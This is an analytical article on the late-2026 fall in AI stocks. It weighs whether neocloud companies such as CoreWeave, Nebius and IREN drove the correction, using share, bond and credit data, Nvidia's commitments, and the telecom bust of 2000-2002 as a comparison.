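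The customers' prepayments are even better evidence, because they bring in cash that did not come directly from Nvidia, though some of it may have originated with Nvidia or Microsoft. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Those investments could have covered at most half of that spending. Anthropic has since raised far more from public investors.

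Supplier finance is risky even when people use the equipment it pays for. In the late 1990s the equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telephone companies, which built working networks and carried real calls. Many of them failed because they could not charge enough to repay their debts, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers. People are clearly using the chips that neoclouds buy, but it is much less certain that OpenAI can charge enough for that use to cover its bills without new investors. Nvidia's support for CoreWeave does not reduce that uncertainty.

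### SoftBank's exposure

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is tied to OpenAI much more closely than Nvidia is to CoreWeave. In February 2026 it announced another $30 billion investment in OpenAI, which would take its total to almost $65 billion and its stake to about 13%. SoftBank has borrowed heavily to pay for its AI investments, so a lower valuation for OpenAI would reduce the value of its assets without reducing its debts.

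SoftBank also finances specialised cloud companies. Niles considers both SoftBank and those companies vulnerable if big technology companies do more of their own computing, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have established businesses to fall back on. A neocloud that depends on SoftBank for funding and OpenAI for rental income could lose both at once. That is a serious risk for a few companies, but CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN raise most of their money from lenders, customers and public shareholders.

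### Chinese companies that train abroad

The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so some Chinese AI companies have rented them in other countries. Niles expects restrictions on training models abroad to reduce demand for chips and computing, which would leave some data centres outside China needing new tenants.

None of the large contracts in the table is with a Chinese company, so the direct damage to the best-known neoclouds should be small. Lower rents could still hurt them. An operator in South-East Asia that loses a Chinese tenant has already paid for its chips, so it will accept almost any price above its running costs. CoreWeave, which has contracted for power in Indonesia and India, may have to compete with such operators for customers before its own sites are finished.

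## Does the AI correction depend on the neoclouds?

Berman began his column of 30 November with the neocloud fund's 50% fall, which he thought had arguably started from extreme valuations. Suppliers had helped to fund their own customers, and he saw a clear risk that losses at one company would spread to others. His main evidence was the CoreWeave bond that sold at face value in June and traded at 75 cents on the dollar by late November. He thought the June 2026 high in AI stocks might stand for many years.

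Berman was still optimistic about AI itself. He wrote that its costs were far higher than its revenues for now, but he expected it to raise productivity significantly. He thought BAI, the broader AI fund, should hold at around $30 for the time being, though prices could weaken further over the coming months and let investors buy more cheaply. Investors would probably need another quarter of results before they believed that AI had not already peaked.

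The claim that the end of the correction depends on the neoclouds appears only in the headline. Berman also treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. If neoclouds are a warning sign, their share prices should fall before those of other AI companies, and should not often fall without the others following. If they cause the correction, their losses must have some way of reaching other companies and must be large enough to matter. If the recovery depends on them, other AI shares should be slow to recover while it is unclear whether neoclouds can repay their debts.

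### Which prices fell first

CoreWeave's shares peaked in May and had fallen 32% to $95 by 12 June as investors took profits and more traders bet against the company, according to Invezz's *Here's why Nebius and CoreWeave stocks have lost momentum lately* (2026). Lenders pulled back over the summer. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely, but insurance against a CoreWeave default also became much more expensive before the worst of the October rout.

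| Measure | May or June | September or early October | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave shares | about $138 (May high) | $92 (6 October) | $46 (6 November) |
| Nebius shares | $287 (18 June high) | $250 (6 October) | $131 (6 November) |
| CoreWeave's 2032 bond | 100 cents (June sale) | n/a | 77.5 cents (20 October) |
| Yearly fee to insure CoreWeave's debt | 547 basis points (end of June) | 881 (12 October) | 1,314 (25 November) |
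| New AI debt in the month | $113 billion (June) | $23 billion (September) | n/a |
| Nasdaq 100 | n/a | 31,361 (October high) | 27,144 (6 November) |

The share prices for 6 October follow from the one-month losses in Thoelcke (2026), in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*.

CoreWeave's shares and the debt market weakened months before Nvidia and the Nasdaq Composite set their records on 6 October. This supports Berman's first claim, but there were also several false alarms. Nebius fell by a third between June and August, then recovered most of the loss in a day. The neocloud fund fell by a quarter from its August high, then recovered. On 25 September, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN all fell while a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 rose (Moadel, 2026, *Neocloud Stocks Fall as Selling Extends After a Week of Research Notes*). The Nasdaq Composite set its record less than two weeks later.

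The real sell-off came with almost no warning. Neocloud shares, chip shares and the Nasdaq all turned down on 7 October, and CoreWeave's bonds began to fall steeply only on the 13th. *Nebius Slides 3% Despite Rosenblatt's New Buy Rating; CoreWeave Slips* (Moadel, 2026) traces the first week's selling to a disputed report about OpenAI's revenue. Doubts about that revenue were therefore affecting prices almost two months before *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had flattened. OpenAI rents from neoclouds and its computing runs largely on Nvidia's chips, so those doubts could have pushed down neocloud and chip shares at once.

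The wider market took longer to react. On 28 October the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was within 1.2% of its record, according to an Associated Press story on Fortune's *Coreweave* page. Most of its stocks had fallen that day, but gains in Nvidia, Broadcom and other AI companies offset the losses. The neocloud fund was more than a quarter below its 6 October close, even after a two-day rally.

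Neocloud shares tend to rise and fall more than the market. Analysts at the research firm BCA estimated their beta at 2.9, compared with about 1.2 for hyperscalers, according to iTiger's *Neocloud Stocks Like CoreWeave Are Having a Moment*. A beta of 2.9 means that a 1% fall in the S&P 500 usually comes with a 2.9% fall in neocloud shares. The S&P 500 fell 5% between 12 October and 6 November, so neoclouds should have lost about 15%, but CoreWeave lost 43% and Nebius 39%. Some of the gap arose because AI and technology shares fell much more than the rest of the index, with the Nasdaq 100 down 12%. But the neoclouds clearly also had problems of their own.

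### Could neocloud losses spread?

After CoreWeave borrowed heavily in the spring, The Information warned that big losses could "ricochet around the financial system". The size of the debt gives some idea of how likely that is.

CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN together owed roughly $65 billion in the autumn, about as much as Alphabet alone planned to spend in the last three months of the year. If all three neoclouds defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of their money, the loss would be $39 billion. US banks have more than $2 trillion of equity, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders do, so even if banks had made all these loans, they would lose less than 2% of it. Smaller neoclouds and data-centre landlords also have debts. If the whole sector owed five times as much as these three companies, the loss would be nearly a tenth of the banks' equity, which would be serious. But bond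 funds, insurers and private credit funds hold a lot of this debt, and a few of those funds could fail without starting a banking crisis.

*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank's November review of financial stability cited forecasts that capital spending by the biggest American technology companies would total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The three neoclouds' debts are little more than 1% of that. The bank also found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most US hyperscalers, and that they were increasingly covering the gap with debt, some of it off their balance sheets.

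This makes it unlikely that neoclouds would bring down the AI market through direct losses, but more plausible that they would do so indirectly. When hyperscalers paid for everything out of profits, they had little reason to care what bond investors thought of CoreWeave. Now they borrow from some of the same investors. If losses on neocloud bonds made those investors demand one percentage point more interest on $1 trillion of hyperscaler debt, hyperscalers would pay an extra $10 billion a year. Microsoft earns that in about 25 days, so the cost alone wouldn't stop hyperscalers from building. A greater danger for neoclouds is that the hyperscalers' own shareholders lose patience, as Alphabet's did at the end of October.

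Nvidia is the other route. By the end of its July quarter, it had disclosed as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies, according to *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The commitments include promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if their tenants default. CoreWeave's $6.3 billion agreement with Nvidia is a small part of this programme.

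The $164.5 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia would probably never have to pay most of it. But it equals about four months of Nvidia's revenue, and any payments would come due when chip sales were falling. Because Nvidia is a large part of the main share indices, this is the strongest argument for Berman's contagion. A portfolio manager could reasonably worry about it without expecting any bank to fail.

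Shares were vulnerable to that sort of worry. Barclays expected AI to account for three quarters of S&P 500 profit growth in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*). In a Barclays survey, 60% of investors saw AI financing as a problem. Rijo thought that figure was low because neoclouds were already struggling to borrow.

There is little sign that neocloud losses caused the wider fall. Croucher reports that the Nasdaq fell 10% in the week to 20 November and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. A few days later, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were together worth about $54 billion. No neocloud in the fund's top three had defaulted, and the main news that week concerned Nvidia's management and accounts. Croucher attributes the fall partly to Nvidia's crisis but mostly to how companies had financed AI, with interest rates high and the Federal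 Reserve still raising them.

### The September dispute

Two research firms took opposite positions on neoclouds just before the collapse. On 21 September, Rothschild & Co Redburn, part of the Rothschild banking group, began covering CoreWeave and Nebius with "sell" ratings. Two days later, SemiAnalysis published its latest ratings of GPU clouds. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe, Kruse et al., 2026) placed both companies in the top tier.

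Redburn thought a temporary boom had inflated neoclouds' profits and share prices. It considered the debt market a better guide because lenders were charging for risks that shareholders largely ignored, as 金融界's *AI算力繁荣遭遇顶流大V质疑* (2026) reports. Redburn cited an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data centre, which traders were quoting at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar three weeks before the rout in CoreWeave's bonds. Lenders' doubts about AI projects therefore can't have begun with CoreWeave.

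Redburn was most worried about the neoclouds' customers, the hyperscalers. They had signed leases that had not yet begun and did not appear as debt on their balance sheets. With these leases included, the hyperscalers had effectively borrowed much more than they seemed to have, and might be unable to pay for the next round of building. On this argument, trouble would spread from the hyperscalers to the neoclouds, the reverse of what Berman feared.

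Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had made a similar calculation. He counted nearly $1.2 trillion of leases that had not started and more than $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. With guarantees and other exposures, the total passed $3 trillion. He worried that the companies had committed to years of spending while demand and technology could change much faster, though he did not accuse anyone of fraud. His total is a poor measure of how much the companies might lose, because it adds up future payments, most of which will buy something useful.

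The SemiAnalysis team based its case on the product and the shortage of GPUs. It reviewed 77 providers, interviewed more than 200 users, and judged only 19 providers worthy of a medal. Nebius had joined CoreWeave at the top and could charge more than most rivals. The team said the supply of GPUs for rent had "gone to zero". Nebius had just announced an increase of about 20% in some of its on-demand prices, its second in three months.

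The two firms could both be right, because SemiAnalysis was rating the service and Redburn the shares, and a neocloud can serve its customers well without earning its shareholders a decent return. They differed more on how long the shortage would last. Redburn's argument depended on rents falling back, and the optimists' on demand staying ahead of supply. By the end of November The Information was reporting unsold servers, which supported Redburn's argument, but a few weeks of falling rents can't show how contracts that run for years will turn out.

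Some analysts remained optimistic in October. The investment firm Rosenblatt began covering Nebius with a "buy" rating on the 9th. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes two camps by 6 November, one that saw a chance to buy into a delayed boom at a discount and another that warned AI spending could stop abruptly. The optimists' best evidence was the roughly $10 billion of new business that Nebius seems to have signed during the rout, much of it with large prepayments. The pessimists could reply that customers had also signed contracts shortly before earlier booms ended.

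Redburn's warning about the sector was well timed, but its ranking of the companies was less accurate. It correctly expected Nebius to fall further than CoreWeave, but it preferred IREN, which it rated "neutral" with a target of $40 a share. Four days later, IREN was at $44.09. By midday on 24 November it had fallen 72% from that price, compared with about 64% for Nebius and 52% for CoreWeave. Redburn had apparently underestimated how harshly investors would treat a small company that still needed $6 billion.

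### Interest rates and limits on building

Dan Niles, who runs Niles Investment Management, put less weight on the neoclouds. In BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia rally gives tech portfolio manager a chance to sell* (2026), he called the Federal Reserve the bigger near-term risk, because higher borrowing costs would make the whole AI expansion more expensive to finance. He had been comparing AI with the dot-com boom since late June. He considered AI a great industrial revolution, like canals, railways and electricity, but expected many users to treat large language models as interchangeable, so that more of the value would go to the apps that choose between them.

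A single interest rate rise has a modest direct effect. If all of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion debt had a floating rate, a quarter-point rise would cost it about $117 million a year, around 9% of the adjusted operating income it expected for 2026. The same rise would barely affect Microsoft. The larger effect would come from investors, who can earn around 5% on US government bonds and may want a much better return before they finance another data centre. CoreWeave's bond prices in October reflected fear of default much more than the general rise in rates, so Niles's explanation applies better to the sector's future than to that month.

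Jordi Visser, another investor, agreed that the Fed was important but expected it to help. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jordi Visser on the December Fed pivot that revives AI stocks* (2026), he thought the meeting that ends on 9 December would decide whether AI shares recovered, and he saw the sell-off as a chance to buy. He also blamed the sell-off on the companies' own fundraising, which had absorbed money that might otherwise have gone into existing shares. He expected lower inflation and easier monetary policy partly because computing rents were falling. Lower rents would hurt neoclouds, so on his view the rest of the AI market could recover while neoclouds were still in trouble.

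Limits on data centres could also affect neoclouds differently from other AI companies. Niles thought ballot measures that restrict construction could reduce demand for AI chips and computing capacity. A neocloud with a finished data centre might gain from such limits, but Nvidia would lose chip sales to the data centres that were not built.

The market's reaction to the elections shows how much of AI's value depended on rapid growth. Bloomberg's Eric Weiner, quoted in Thoelcke's article on CoreWeave and Nebius, said that companies had planned to expand in Texas and Ohio, where newly elected governors intended to stop them. He said investors had expected "astronomical growth" and were now looking at something incremental. CoreWeave had more to lose than most because it had yet to bring 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power into use.

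But the elections cannot explain how the fall began, though they may well have made it worse. CoreWeave's shares had already dropped from $92 to about $61 by 29 October, before the vote, which was two thirds of their fall up to 6 November. A governor's opposition is also not a ban, and companies can build in other states or abroad. Some sites already have their permits.

### The telecom bust

The collapse of the new telephone and internet carriers between 2000 and 2002 is the closest precedent for Berman's argument. Those carriers borrowed heavily, partly from suppliers such as Lucent, to lay fibre-optic cable. By autumn 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit, or roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's commitments equal a little over a third of its yearly revenue, based on its latest quarter. Unlike Lucent, which lent customers money directly, Nvidia has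 mostly promised to pay only if a tenant fails or capacity goes unsold.

Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a carrier that connected offices through rooftop radio links. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. Global Crossing followed in January 2002. The largest failure was WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt.

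| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Technology shares peak | 5,049 |
| April 2001 | Winstar goes bankrupt | about 2,000 |
| July 2002 | WorldCom goes bankrupt | about 1,300 |
| October 2002 | Technology shares reach their low | 1,114 |
| April 2004 | WorldCom leaves bankruptcy as MCI | about 2,000 |
| April 2015 | Nasdaq closes above its 2000 peak | 5,056 |

Technology shares peaked more than a year before Winstar failed, so the carriers' defaults were a late sign of trouble. The shares reached their low 11 weeks after WorldCom's bankruptcy. By the time WorldCom settled with its creditors and left bankruptcy, the Nasdaq had risen by about three quarters from that low. Investors had waited for the worst failures to become known, but not for the debts to be settled. If AI followed the same course, the recovery could begin while neoclouds were still negotiating with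 their lenders.

The long-term record gives Berman more support. The Nasdaq took 15 years to pass its 2000 peak, which makes it more plausible that a high in AI stocks could stand for many years. Rate cuts may not stop a decline, either. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but technology shares kept falling until October 2002.

One precedent is weak evidence, and neoclouds differ from the telecom carriers in important ways. Many carriers laid cable before they had customers for it, and by the end of the boom they were using only a small fraction of their fibre. Neoclouds have usually signed a customer before they buy the chips, and some have collected much of the cost in advance. Long-distance capacity became much cheaper during the telecom boom, whereas the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.95 in May 2025 to $2.65 a year later,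 according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

A signed contract still depends on the customer honouring it. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has described loans of this kind as "lending against narrative", Webull reports. Lenders lose money if demand slows and hyperscalers renegotiate, but shareholders keep the gains if demand grows. The risk is lower with Microsoft, which can easily pay what it owes, than with OpenAI, whose commitments depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

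Fibre also lasts much longer than GPUs. It can carry traffic for decades, so buyers of bankrupt carriers' networks got useful assets at a low price, and the surplus lasted for years. A GPU may earn good rents for only four to six years. Lenders who seize old chips would probably recover less than lenders who seized cable, but a glut of chips should also clear sooner, because surplus chips wear out or become too costly to run. The buildings and power connections would last much longer than the chips.

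AI investment is also larger relative to the economy, at 3.6% of US economic output by Parekh's estimate, compared with peaks of 1.1% for telecom and the internet and 2.2% for railways. A sudden stop would therefore do more damage than the telecom bust did, though most of the spending comes from companies far stronger than the neoclouds.

### Can AI shares recover first?

In late November and early December some AI shares recovered while neocloud debt did not. The Nasdaq 100 rebounded sharply on 23 November, and by the end of the month it had regained about a third of its losses since October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached its record on 25 November. In early December CoreWeave's shares fell again, but Anthropic's stayed well above their offering price.

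Berman would call most of this a bounce after excessive selling. He may be right, since the Nasdaq 100 was still 14% below its October high when he wrote, and two weeks is too short to tell a recovery from a pause. But the gains are evidence against a strict reading of his headline, because investors were already willing to buy other AI companies while they doubted that CoreWeave could repay its unsecured lenders.

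The results due from late January will give a better answer. If Nvidia and the hyperscalers reached new highs while CoreWeave's 2032 bond still traded near 75 cents, that would prove the headline wrong. If they reported strong profits but their shares did not rise until neoclouds could borrow cheaply again, Berman would have a much stronger case. Weak results from the hyperscalers would push both groups down, and investors would learn little about which depended on the other.
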